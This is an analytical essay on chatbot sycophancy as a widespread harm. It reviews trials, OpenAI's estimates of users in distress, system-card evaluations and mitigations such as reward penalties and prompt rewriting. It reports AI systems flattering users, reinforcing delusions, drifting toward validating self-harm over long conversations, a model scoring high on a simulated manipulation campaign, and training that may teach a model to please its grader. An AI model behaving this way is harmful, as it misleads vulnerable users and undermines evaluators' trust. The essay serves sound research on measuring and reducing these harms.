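A small risk to many people can produce more cases than a large risk to a few. Geoffrey Rose's *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985) illustrates this with Down's syndrome. Mothers aged 40 or over had by far the highest risk, at 13 or more per 1,000 births, but they had only 1% of all babies and 13% of those with Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had a risk of 0.7 per 1,000, but they had about half of the affected babies because there were so many of these mothers.

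Rose, an epidemiologist, distinguished two ways to prevent disease. A high-risk strategy finds the most susceptible people and protects them, while a population strategy slightly lowers everyone's exposure. For chatbots, a high-risk strategy might detect users who seem suicidal or deluded and answer them more carefully. A population strategy would make the chatbot a little less agreeable with everyone.

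Rose thought that the two strategies rarely compete, but he gave priority to finding and controlling the causes that act on whole populations. He also saw that population strategies are unpopular because a measure can do a population a lot of good while offering each person very little. He called this the prevention paradox. For example, a user with a franker chatbot would notice that it praised them less, but probably wouldn't notice that a quarrel had ended a few days sooner as a result.

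Widespread causes are also hard to detect. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, Rose wrote, studies comparing people with and without lung cancer would lead researchers to conclude that the disease was genetic, because only susceptibility would differ. Chatbot research could have the same problem as use spreads. If nearly everyone talks to an agreeable chatbot, comparing users who became psychotic with users who stayed well will show differences in family history and drug use, and the chatbot will look irrelevant. Randomised trials avoid this by giving some people a different chatbot.

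Rose's argument doesn't guarantee that most harm falls on ordinary users. If 1% of users are vulnerable and their risk is more than 99 times everyone else's, most cases will come from that 1%. This may be true of psychosis, but it seems much less likely for unresolved quarrels. Rose was comparing different groups' risks of the same outcome, so we can't use his argument to show that a million slightly worse evenings outweigh a nerve agent attack.

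### A small shift in everyone

The same reasoning applies to outcomes that vary by degree. Using data from a long-running heart study, Rose calculated that lowering a whole population's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would correspond to about a 30% reduction in deaths attributable to blood pressure.

For chatbots, the nearest equivalent is the gap of 0.2 standard deviations in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found between users of affirming and neutral AIs. Suppose satisfaction follows a bell curve, everyone's falls by that amount, and people count as badly off if they are more than two standard deviations below the original average. The share who are badly off then rises from 2.3% to 3.6%, because it now includes people who started between 1.8 and 2 standard deviations below that average.

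Hardly anyone would notice a change that small in themselves, yet the badly off group grows by more than half, or about 13,000 people per million. The share of people more than three standard deviations below the average grows even faster in relative terms, nearly doubling from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 390.

This calculation assumes that everyone shifts equally. A trial reports an average difference, and very different patterns can produce the same average:

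| Who becomes less satisfied | Average fall | Share badly off afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by 0.2 standard deviations | 0.2 | 3.6% |
| Only the more satisfied half, by 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.3% |
| A random tenth of people, by 2 | 0.2 | 7.0% |

The badly off group triples in the third pattern but gains no new members in the second. The trial found that effects were no stronger among people with weak social ties, which is consistent with an equal shift, but it wasn't designed to distinguish these patterns.

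The bell curve is also an assumption. Satisfaction in the neutral group averaged 5.70 out of 7, and the reported effect size implies a standard deviation of a little under one point. A bell curve with those values would put about 9% of people above the top of the scale. Two standard deviations below the average is about 3.8, just under the midpoint, so the extra 13,000 people per million would have gone from roughly neutral to slightly dissatisfied with their social lives, which is far from isolation.

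### From 1 in 23 to 43,000 per million

In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, one more person fitted the team's "dependency" profile for every 23 who used a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one. That is about 43,000 extra cases per million people exposed. Applying that rate to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users gives 52 million extra cases, but this is not a meaningful estimate.

One problem is statistical. The trial's p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 87,000 extra cases per million.

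Another is that a "case" is only a pattern of answers to a questionnaire, and no doctor would diagnose an illness from that.

The trial's health measurements also limit how ill these people can have been. Suppose the friendly chatbot affected nobody else's health. If the extra 4.3% of participants had each lost two standard deviations of emotional health, the average would have fallen by about 0.09, but the trial's confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 0.05. If they had each lost one standard deviation, the average would have fallen by about 0.04, which is within the interval. The result is therefore consistent with some real suffering, but probably not with 43,000 severe illnesses per million users.

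The trial's conditions also differed from ordinary use. The researchers paid people £12 an hour, offered them a menu of topics and took the chatbot away at the end. Ordinary users can stop when they get bored, which should reduce the risk, but some talk for hours a day, which might increase it. Few people choose between a very friendly chatbot and a deliberately cold one, and the gap between a typical commercial chatbot and a slightly more reserved version would presumably be smaller.

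### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of the company's weekly users show signs of three problems at the severe end of the range. The last column applies those shares to 1.2 billion weekly users.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users, October 2025 | Equivalent at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
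| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million |

Between 1.8 million and 4.4 million users a week have mental health conversations that raise safety concerns. The exact total is uncertain because some users fall into more than one group. Over a year it would be higher, unless the same people showed these signs every week. OpenAI calls these conversations "extremely rare", which is fair as a description of the percentages, but the number of people is still very large.

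The last column assumes that the shares haven't changed since October 2025, although OpenAI warned that its estimates might "change materially" as its methods and users changed. The user count is also uncertain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that, according to OpenAI, the count can include people with several accounts or devices more than once.

False alarms could make a bigger difference. OpenAI explains that its detection system has to allow some mistakes to catch a useful share of the real cases, as a screening test for a rare disease does. If the system wrongly flagged only 1 in every 2,000 users who are well, even an error rate that low would account for 0.05% of all users, or five in every seven of those flagged for psychosis or mania. The system also misses some people who are ill, and OpenAI doesn't give either error rate.

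Even perfect detection wouldn't establish that ChatGPT caused any of this, because OpenAI had no comparison group. Someone already planning suicide may open ChatGPT because it is available at any hour, and the reply might make things worse, make no difference, or persuade them to call someone. The figure of 840,000 users with signs of psychosis or mania would be the same whether ChatGPT was responsible for 1 in 100 of those cases (8,400 people) or none.

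Emotional attachment is a different case, because nobody could be attached to ChatGPT without using it. The open question is whether the attachment does harm. OpenAI's definition of a concerning pattern includes attachment at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. But a system that reads messages can't detect whether the user has stopped meeting friends unless the user mentions it.

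### The case for taking population effects more seriously

Cheng and colleagues argue that sycophancy is a risk to society at large and not a "niche risk". In their experiments, adjusting for people's demographics, personality and attitudes to AI hardly changed the effect of sycophancy. They conclude that anyone can be susceptible, including people who are mentally well and are familiar with the technology.

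They also describe sycophancy as a "systemic risk to user judgment", because AI systems can produce affirming replies on a scale that no human flatterer could. A person with one flattering friend usually has a blunt one too, and the two partly correct each other. If hundreds of millions of people ask the same few models, and those models all tend to side with the user, nothing cancels out that tendency.

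Market pressure makes sycophancy worse because users prefer affirming replies. Developers have a strong incentive to fix a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, since it does them no good, but they may lose customers if they make a chatbot less flattering. This is the best reason to think that sycophancy gets too little attention relative to its size, and that an extra hour of work on it could achieve more than an extra hour on a problem that already has large teams.

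Ifländer and colleagues add that these harms are easy to overlook because they build up gradually and the person may never recognise them. Some fall on people who never used the chatbot, such as the sister who doesn't get an apology and has no way of knowing why. They cite a review of 144 public safety datasets that found little coverage of emotional harm. They also reject measuring harm to a society by adding up harms to individuals, because they believe the two differ in kind. For example, if enough people got used to company that demands nothing of them, everyone's expectations of friendship might change.

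That last possibility is worth taking seriously, but the paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure it. Much of its evidence comes from extreme cases, such as the logs of delusional spirals, which can't show what happens to typical users.

Ibrahim and colleagues have better evidence on that point. They argue that their trial extends concern about sycophancy from rare failures to effects on the whole population, because small changes in individuals add up across hundreds of millions of users. That is right if the changes are real and persist. But they also write that sycophancy can have "lasting effects even on the median user", which the trial didn't establish. It measured people while they were using the chatbot and at the end of the three weeks, so it can't show how long the effects last after people stop.

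Making chatbots agree less readily in everyday conversation might also prevent some of the severe cases. Delusional spirals seem to involve the same habit of endorsing whatever the user proposes, so reducing it for all users could protect vulnerable people whom no detection system would have found.

### The case for putting catastrophes first

The strongest reason to put catastrophic misuse first is that it is irreversible. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, and most people who have put off an apology can still make it, but nobody can withdraw a pathogen once it is spreading. If developers spend another year gathering evidence about flattery before acting, a small harm continues for another year, whereas the first evidence of catastrophic misuse may be a catastrophe. So it would make sense to deal with catastrophic misuse first even if the two had equal expected harm.

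Some everyday harms are irreversible too, such as a suicide or a divorce based on bad advice. But they don't threaten millions of people at once, and developers can learn from early cases in time to prevent later ones.

Small effects may also fade, as the extra appeal of friendly chatbots did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that friends and relatives can still limit a flattering chatbot's effect on someone's judgment by pushing back. Benefits may offset small harms too, and anyone who multiplies a small harm by a billion users has to multiply small benefits in the same way. Kirk and colleagues found that people's mood after a conversation was about 2.5 percentage points more positive with a friendly chatbot than with a cold one, although this benefit faded over the month.

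It is also legitimate to want agreeable company. People choose friends who take their side, and few of us think they need protecting from those friends. In the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who preferred the affirming chatbot tended to say it understood them best, which is a sensible reason to choose a companion. On this view, slightly lower satisfaction with other people is a downside that adults may accept, as they accept poor sleep after a party.

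The argument from choice works only if people know what they are choosing, but users often mistake affirming replies for objective ones. Cheng and colleagues point out that people usually seek advice to get an outside view, so someone who makes that mistake may end up worse off than if they had never asked. They also suggest that preferences may change once people can see the sycophancy. Participants in the choice experiment had exchanged only three rounds of messages with each chatbot, too few to learn what weeks of use would be like. The argument is therefore strong for a user who wants company but weak for one who wants to know who was right, and it doesn't apply to the sister.

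Because catastrophic misuse can cause irreversible harm, it justifies most safety effort, but everyday effects still warrant more than a token share. The split should depend on what the next hour or the next million dollars would achieve in each area. A three-week trial with 1,400 people costs very little compared with training a leading model, and it needs psychologists more than weapons experts, so the two kinds of work compete less than they appear to in arguments about priorities.

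### Quantities nobody has measured

Several of the numbers that would settle the comparison are missing:

- **Exposure.** Nobody has counted how many people receive unwarranted affirmation about their personal lives in a typical week, across all chatbots.
- **Persistence.** No trial of affirmation has followed people for more than three weeks, or checked whether they recover when they stop.
- **Distribution.** Published averages don't reveal whether many people change a little or a few change a lot.
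- **Consequences.** Nobody knows how many lost friendships, missed apologies or illnesses correspond to a shift of 0.2 standard deviations on a questionnaire.
- **Attribution.** It is unknown how many of the users with signs of psychosis or suicidal planning would be well without a chatbot, or how many others would be worse off without one.

Companies that already run experiments on millions of users could measure most of the small, common harms, at least among adults who agree to take part. The chance that a chatbot helps someone kill a million people is harder to estimate because it has never happened, so estimates will continue to depend on expert judgment.

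## What safety evaluations measure and miss

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic now both test how their models handle subjects such as emotional dependence, delusions and self-harm, as well as jailbreaks and dangerous instructions. But most of the newer tests score a model's replies to simulated users, so they can't measure how conversations affect real people.

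### Tests in current system cards

Developers publish many of their results in system cards, reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, has more than 200 pages. About 30 cover chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and about four cover suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

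Most of the misuse tests are refusal tests or attacks. Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and 94.67% of the replies were harmless when the model had no system prompt. One outside firm used more than 6,700 prompts to try to get the model to help with cyberattacks.

Anthropic measures sycophancy, defined as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition", in a separate automated audit. In about 4,100 sessions, an investigator model plays users and sets up situations, and a judge model scores the results on several dozen qualities, including sycophancy, encouraging delusions, supporting users' own decision-making, and warmth. Fable 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than earlier Claude models.

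This score can rank models, but it can't show how often they flatter people, because the judge scores every session for sycophancy, even those about weapons or computer code. Suppose 5% of sessions invite flattery, and a model scores 6 in those and 1 in the rest. Its average is 1.25. If the developer lowers the 6 to 4, a large improvement, the average falls only to 1.15. Anthropic warns that such scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms.

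In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health. Automated graders check whether each reply breaks OpenAI's rules, including those on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. In December 2025, OpenAI said it builds these tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent average use.

OpenAI has in effect extended the refusal test to a new subject. A chatbot might fail if it told the woman in the birthday quarrel that she needed nobody else, but it would probably still pass if it took her side every evening.

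### Manipulation as a weapon

Developers' frameworks for catastrophic risk define manipulation in ways that leave out sycophancy. Anthropic has two tiers. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

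In one test, Anthropic has the model run a campaign lasting several simulated weeks on invented social media platforms. The model tries to discourage a candidate's voters in one scenario and to inflame divisions between social groups in another. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards scored in the Tier 2 range. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to have become too easy and the targets were simulated, and it released the model.

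OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement under that framework. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

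Anthropic and Google DeepMind both guard against people using a model to manipulate others. A chatbot that makes its own user slightly overconfident doesn't meet either company's definition. The interpersonal skills in Tier 2 resemble those a companion app uses, but Anthropic's test measures whether a model can run a campaign when told to, not whether it influences its users unprompted.

### From one message to a whole conversation

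Anthropic's results on suicide and self-harm show how much a single-message test can miss. The score on that test is the share of replies that are harmless. In the longer test, Claude Opus 4.6 plays a user with a set persona and aims, and the score is the share of conversations in which the model being tested behaved appropriately throughout.

| Model | One message, no system prompt | One message, Claude app | Conversation, no system prompt | Conversation, Claude app |
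|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 100% | 60% | 94% |
| Opus 5 | 99.3% | 100% | 69% | 90% |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 99.8% | 63% | 90% |

The drop from 99.3% to 60% is partly due to stricter scoring, since one poor reply can make a whole conversation fail. If each reply independently had a 95% chance of being appropriate, only 60% of ten-reply conversations would be appropriate throughout. The margin of error on Fable 5.1's 60% is 14 points, which is too wide to rank these models.

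But Anthropic's reviewers also found signs of real drift, with the model sometimes relaxing a limit it had already set. When discussing self-harm, the model sometimes discouraged it but also acknowledged that it can bring relief, which implied that it was a valid way of coping. A refusal test would miss this kind of unwarranted validation. For eating disorders, where Replika did worst, Anthropic reviews longer conversations by hand and reports no score.

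*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes a 40-turn test by OpenAI that also detected drift. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave desirable replies less often as conversations about suicide and self-harm grew longer, while the October version was more stable.

Few safety tests use long conversations. Morrin notes that many researchers settle on five turns, which are easy to annotate, but that harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Anthropic lists very long interactions among the blind spots of its audit.

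### ChatGPT as its users meet it

The Claude results also depend heavily on the system prompt. Researchers usually test models by having software send messages automatically through a programming interface (API), but ordinary users use a website or app where the company adds its own instructions and filters.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes for GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 14 opening messages came from an existing benchmark and covered conspiracy theories, signs of psychosis or mania, and pseudoscience. Each message was used with both models by both routes, for a total of 56 conversations. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. For the website conversations, research assistants pasted each message into ChatGPT by hand.

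Two assistants graded every reply for four undesirable behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four desirable ones (pushing back, calming the user, changing the subject and suggesting outside help). They gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3, and the team calculated

mean intensity = total strength of all instances / number of replies

GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for undesirable behaviour through the API as on the website, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website, though the gap was smaller. Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction to API results.

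On the website, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 for undesirable behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues still conclude that GPT-5 showed nearly one sycophantic behaviour per reply. That may overstate how often it happened, because a mean intensity of 1 could also come from one strong instance in every third reply.

The two models suggested outside help about equally often on the website, but at different times. GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth turn and then declined. GPT-5's increased throughout the conversation and peaked near the end, when the user was deepest in the false belief. The averages don't show this difference, which could matter a great deal to someone in a crisis.

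The team also compared its API results from early October 2025 with the original benchmark's results from mid-August. In August, GPT-5 had shown roughly ten times as much undesirable as desirable behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed, although the API name was the same. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, which may explain the change.

The exact ratios are uncertain because the audit included only 14 conversations for each model and route. It also used temporary chats without memory, so it couldn't test whether a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations makes the problem worse.

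### Scoring the course of a conversation

Morrin proposes to make the whole dialogue the unit of evaluation. Suppose a grader scores five replies for endorsing a false belief, from 0 (no endorsement) to 2 (strong endorsement):

- Conversation A: 0, 0, 1, 2, 2
- Conversation B: 2, 2, 1, 0, 0
- Conversation C: 0, 2, 1, 2, 0

All three conversations average 1, even though the chatbot gives in during A and corrects itself in B. B and C would both pass a test of the last reply, although the user in C received strong endorsement twice. All three would fail if each conversation were given a single pass-or-fail mark.

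Morrin wants evaluators to report when warning signs first appear, how they build up, and whether the chatbot keeps intervening. Evaluators could count the turns before the first high-risk reply and compare that number across versions of a chatbot. They would also run much longer conversations to check whether a five-turn test predicts what happens after 200 turns.

The SIM-VAIL audit is an attempt to score conversations in this way. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Nature Medicine, 2026) describes its 30 kinds of simulated user. Each combines one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as having a belief validated, becoming dependent on the chatbot or playing down symptoms. Conversations last up to ten turns, and a judge model scores the chatbot on 13 mental-health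 scales, each from 1 to 10. Clinicians also rated conversations to check the automated scores.

SIM-VAIL includes a simulated user with obsessive-compulsive disorder who keeps asking for a guarantee that something terrible won't happen. Saying once that everything will be fine is kind and probably harmless, but saying it ten times can feed the compulsion, because the relief teaches the user to ask again whenever doubt returns. SIM-VAIL has a scale for these reassurance loops. Its simulated users have instructions never to ask for methods of self-harm or violence, so most refusal tests would have little to measure in these conversations.

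SIM-VAIL's users have a clinical vulnerability and steer the conversation towards a particular failure, so the audit can't show how chatbots affect typical users. The team included control users for comparison. Morrin argues that evaluators should also follow conversations with people who have no apparent vulnerability.

### Simulated users and automated judges

Simulated users make long tests affordable, but they can behave in ways that no person would. In one conversation in the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, reported riding in an ambulance and then arrived at hospital, apparently while still typing messages to the chatbot. GPT-5 responded positively throughout. The team treats this as a failure by the chatbot, which had lost touch with reality, but the simulated user was also behaving unrealistically.

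Tests with simulated users cannot measure how a chatbot affects a person's sleep or contact with family. Simulated users may also leave out the small hints by which people reveal distress. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate their simulated users against real conversations.

Anthropic tests new models by having them continue real conversations about mental health struggles that users had shared through its feedback button. The users' messages are authentic, but the earlier replies came from whichever model they were using at the time. A new model might have steered the conversation elsewhere before it reached that point.

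Automated judges have a different weakness, which is that they lack a precise standard for what counts as sycophancy. In the ChatGPT audit, the two human graders lacked one too, and their scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-5, as a third grader, agreed with each of them more than they agreed with each other, and the main results held whoever did the grading. But the maths and medical test showed that changing the judge can more than halve a sycophancy rate.

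AI judges may also favour models like themselves. Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 that some transcripts of bad behaviour came from Claude and others from a rival model. Mythos 5.1 marked the supposed Claude transcripts more leniently, but only by 0.1 points out of 10. This test detects favouritism towards a name, but it wouldn't detect an error that the judge shares with the model it is judging, such as treating a flattering reply as simply kind.

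### From replies to people

Even a perfect assessment of a transcript would not show how the conversation affected the user. Morrin points out that two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, and that psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes those who say the least.

Morrin wants researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers would then track these people's sleep and behaviour. In severe cases, patients could donate their transcripts and let researchers link them to health records, including hospital admissions and changes in medication. With enough patients, researchers could begin to estimate how often these harms occur instead of relying on anecdotes.

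An adequate programme would combine four methods, because each covers something the others miss. The delays below are rough estimates.

| Method | What it measures | Main cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of short exchanges | Whether a new model is more sycophantic than the last | Writing new prompts and checking the judge | Hours or days |
| Long simulated conversations | Whether behaviour worsens over time | Computing and human review | Days or weeks |
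| Monitoring of real use | How often the behaviour occurs | Privacy safeguards and error checking | Days, but only after release |
| Randomised trial | What the behaviour does to people | Participants' pay and researchers' time | Months |

Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but they lose their value if developers train models on the prompts. Long conversations take a lot of work to evaluate when people have to check them. The 56 conversations in the ChatGPT audit contained 1,120 replies, each graded twice by hand, and the paper appeared about six months after the tests. Monitoring can reveal problems that no tester imagined, but only after users have experienced them. OpenAI's weekly rates of apparent psychosis and emotional attachment, covered in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, are an example of such monitoring, and only the company can produce them.

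Trials are slow, but they cost less than one might expect. Paying participants £12 an hour for their conversations in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues would have cost at most about £81,000, not counting surveys, staff and computing.

Time is the harder constraint, because a model can be replaced before a trial of it is finished. If researchers had begun a trial of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, the day its system card appeared, and allowed two weeks for recruitment, four for conversations and four for analysis, they would have finished on 10 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model's successor the day before. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists updates to several GPT-6 models in October alone.

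Researchers can keep a trial useful after its model becomes obsolete by testing a behaviour instead of a product. Kirk and colleagues varied the amount of friendliness in one model and then placed other models on the same scale. Similarly, a trial could estimate how a given amount of affirmation affects people, and a benchmark could measure how much of it each new model shows. Researchers would still need to repeat the trial from time to time, because voice, memory or a more persuasive model could change the effect of the same amount of affirmation.

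Developers could also add questions about well-being and relationships to A/B tests like the one OpenAI ran on the GPT-4o update.

### Whether developers overweight rare failures

Anthropic and OpenAI test ordinary behaviour, and some of their tests are long enough to catch a model that gradually gives in. The criticism that they give too much weight to rare failures is better supported by how they respond to poor results than by what they test. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and it released the public version with special biological safeguards. The thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concern catastrophic risks, so a high sycophancy score alone wouldn't cross one.

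The same model handled only 60% of the self-harm conversations appropriately without a system prompt. In response, Anthropic relied largely on the Claude app's system prompt, which it updated before launch, and encouraged other developers to add comparable protections. OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode that problems with a model's personality could block a launch, but it did not specify what score would block one.

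Catastrophic misuse can be irreversible, which justifies some of this imbalance, but the difference in how developers gather evidence is harder to justify. Anthropic studies people when it evaluates biological risk. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the newer model's system card on an exercise in which participants attempted difficult scientific tasks with the model's help. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But Anthropic's sycophancy score comes from one model playing the user and another grading the transcript, even though sycophancy is much easier to study in people. Researchers can observe its effects on consenting adults without bringing anyone close to building a weapon.

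## Reducing the harm, and what is lost by doing so

Developers can make a chatbot less agreeable without waiting for better trials. They can do this most directly by changing what training rewards, since preference training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency in the chatbot. They can also change the chatbot's instructions and the product around it, and governments have started to require some of these changes. But many users like what these measures remove, and a chatbot that disagrees too readily can also mislead people.

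### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues calculated how much a developer would have to subtract from the reward to stop training from increasing sycophancy. The corrected reward is

corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement

where agreement is 1 if the reply endorses a user's false belief and 0 otherwise. The smallest penalty that works is

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)

Here β is the strength of optimisation, m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting replies. If the formula gives a negative number, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero.

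Suppose every agreeing reply earns 0.5 more reward than every correcting one. Then m₁ is e^(0.5β) times m₀, and the penalty is 0.5 at any strength. If the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, optimisation at strength 4 would raise that to 76%, but with the penalty it stays at 30%. The penalty therefore stops training from adding to the starting model's sycophancy but doesn't reduce it. Training can still favour a clear correction over a muddled one, because the penalty doesn't change how correcting replies compare with each other.

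The average reward is a poor guide to the right penalty. In the earlier example, nine in ten agreeing replies are subtle and the tenth is so blunt that it almost never wins. Corrections receive a slightly higher reward on average, so a developer checking only averages would set no penalty, but the formula gives a penalty of 0.39 at strength 1 and 0.47 at strength 4.

All of this requires a reliable way to detect agreement. A developer could use a language model as a judge, train a small classifier, or look for a pattern in the chatbot's internal activity that accompanies it. But a reply can take the user's side by leaving things out, and mild endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality. The people who sorted replies for Cheng and colleagues often disagreed about whether a reply was mildly endorsing the user or neutral.

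Training also increases the share of agreeing replies that a detector misses. Suppose it misses one in ten of the starting model's agreeing replies. With a penalty of 0.5 and optimisation of strength 4, the true share of agreeing replies rises from 30% to 41%, and the detector now misses nearly half of them. The share that it catches falls from 27% to 23%, so the developer would think that sycophancy had gone down.

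The developer also has to know when the user is wrong. If a user's belief is true and 70% of the starting model's replies agree with it, the same reward gap would raise that share to 95% at strength 4, but a penalty applied by mistake would hold it at 70%. Developers can check factual beliefs, but they can't check who was right about the birthday dinner.

Shapira and colleagues derived this penalty but did not train a chatbot with it. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that best-of-N sampling then chose fewer sycophantic replies. No one has tested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of training's benefits than a cruder one.

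### Retraining Claude on relationship conversations

Another approach is to train models on invented examples. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) did this with Google's PaLM models, which then stopped following users' incorrect opinions. The method worked best after the researchers removed claims that the model couldn't identify as true or false on its own. The same filter would presumably exclude most family disputes.

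Anthropic used invented conversations to improve Claude's advice on relationships. It first looked at how users pushed back in conversations where Claude became sycophantic. Some criticised Claude's first assessment, and others gave a lot of one-sided detail. Anthropic built training scenarios around these patterns and had Claude write two replies to each. A separate copy of Claude then graded how well the replies followed Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave.

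Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, which users had shared through its feedback button. Each new model was given part of a conversation, with the earlier replies presented as its own, and continued it. This makes the test harder, because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Sycophancy also fell across all personal guidance, although the new scenarios were only about relationships.

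In one of these conversations, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from conversations that Anthropic chose because earlier models had failed in them, so it can't show how much sycophancy fell in ordinary use. If some of those failures were Opus 4.6's own, the selection also made that model look worse. Anthropic changed many other things between the two models and says it can't tell how much the new scenarios contributed. Claude models did the grading, so training could have taught Claude to write what the grader scores highly.

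### Asking instead of telling

Changing what a chatbot reads before it answers is much cheaper than retraining it. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user's phrasing affects sycophancy. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions without clear answers, on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements that asserted or denied the claim with varying certainty, from a plain assertion to "I am convinced".

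GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all the versions, and two judge models scored the replies from 0 to 15 for sycophancy. Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, and replies to statements scored about 3.6 points higher, or 24% of the scale. Among the statements, sycophancy increased with the user's certainty and was higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes".

The team then had a model turn each statement into a question before answering it. In the one-step version, the same model rewrote the statement and answered it. In the two-step version, one model rewrote it and passed only the question to another. The published coefficients imply these reductions in the odds of a higher sycophancy score:

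| Method | Reduction in odds |
|---|---|
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic | 46% |
| One-step rewriting | 62% |
| Two-step rewriting | 81% |

The advantage over a plain instruction is useful, but part of it comes from how the team defined sycophancy, because a bare question gives the chatbot no opinion to agree with. The two-step method works best, probably because the answering model never receives the user's opinion, but this also means it can't detect that the user is upset.

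The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary of the study for general readers, recommends that developers add the rewriting instruction to their system prompts and that users ask questions instead of stating beliefs. It also cautions that the prompts were artificial and the conversations only one message long. The advice would help less when a user describes a quarrel. The woman who insulted her sister did ask a question, but she still gave only her own side of the evening.

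Some users have found similar methods for themselves. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. By their keyword count, about 8% of the discussion concerned custom prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy. One user suggested asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas rather than whether they had caused a reaction. Others told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning, compared its answers with another chatbot's, or learned to skip the compliments.

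### Settings, reminders and memory

Developers can also give users control over a chatbot's manner. OpenAI's (2026) announcement of GPT-4o's retirement describes base styles such as "Friendly" and separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These settings should help people who find effusive chatbots tiresome. They may do little to improve users' judgment, because tone had little effect on it in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. A user who turns down the warmth could get the same flattering verdict in plainer words and trust it more.

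A setting for disagreement would be more useful, but many of the people who need it wouldn't choose it, so the default matters more than the alternatives offered. Most people in the blind comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred the affirming chatbot, and users who mistake affirming replies for objective ones have no reason to look for the setting. The sister, who has the most to gain from a franker answer, doesn't get to choose the setting.

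Break reminders interrupt long sessions. They might help someone in a delusional spiral, but they don't change what the chatbot says, and a person who asks for five minutes of reassurance every evening would never see one.

Limiting a chatbot's memory removes some of what pushes it towards agreement. According to Noshin and colleagues, Anthropic advises users to start new conversations, in which the chatbot no longer reads its earlier replies. The gain is probably modest, since a long conversation history or a profile of the user made bad replies more common by only a few percentage points in the tests described earlier.

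Forgetting also makes some answers worse. Opus 4.7 gave its better answer about the clingy messages because it could use what the user had written earlier. A chatbot that remembered its conversations with the woman over the last four evenings could point out that she had asked for the same reassurance each time and still hadn't phoned her sister.

### Needless disagreement and unwelcome honesty

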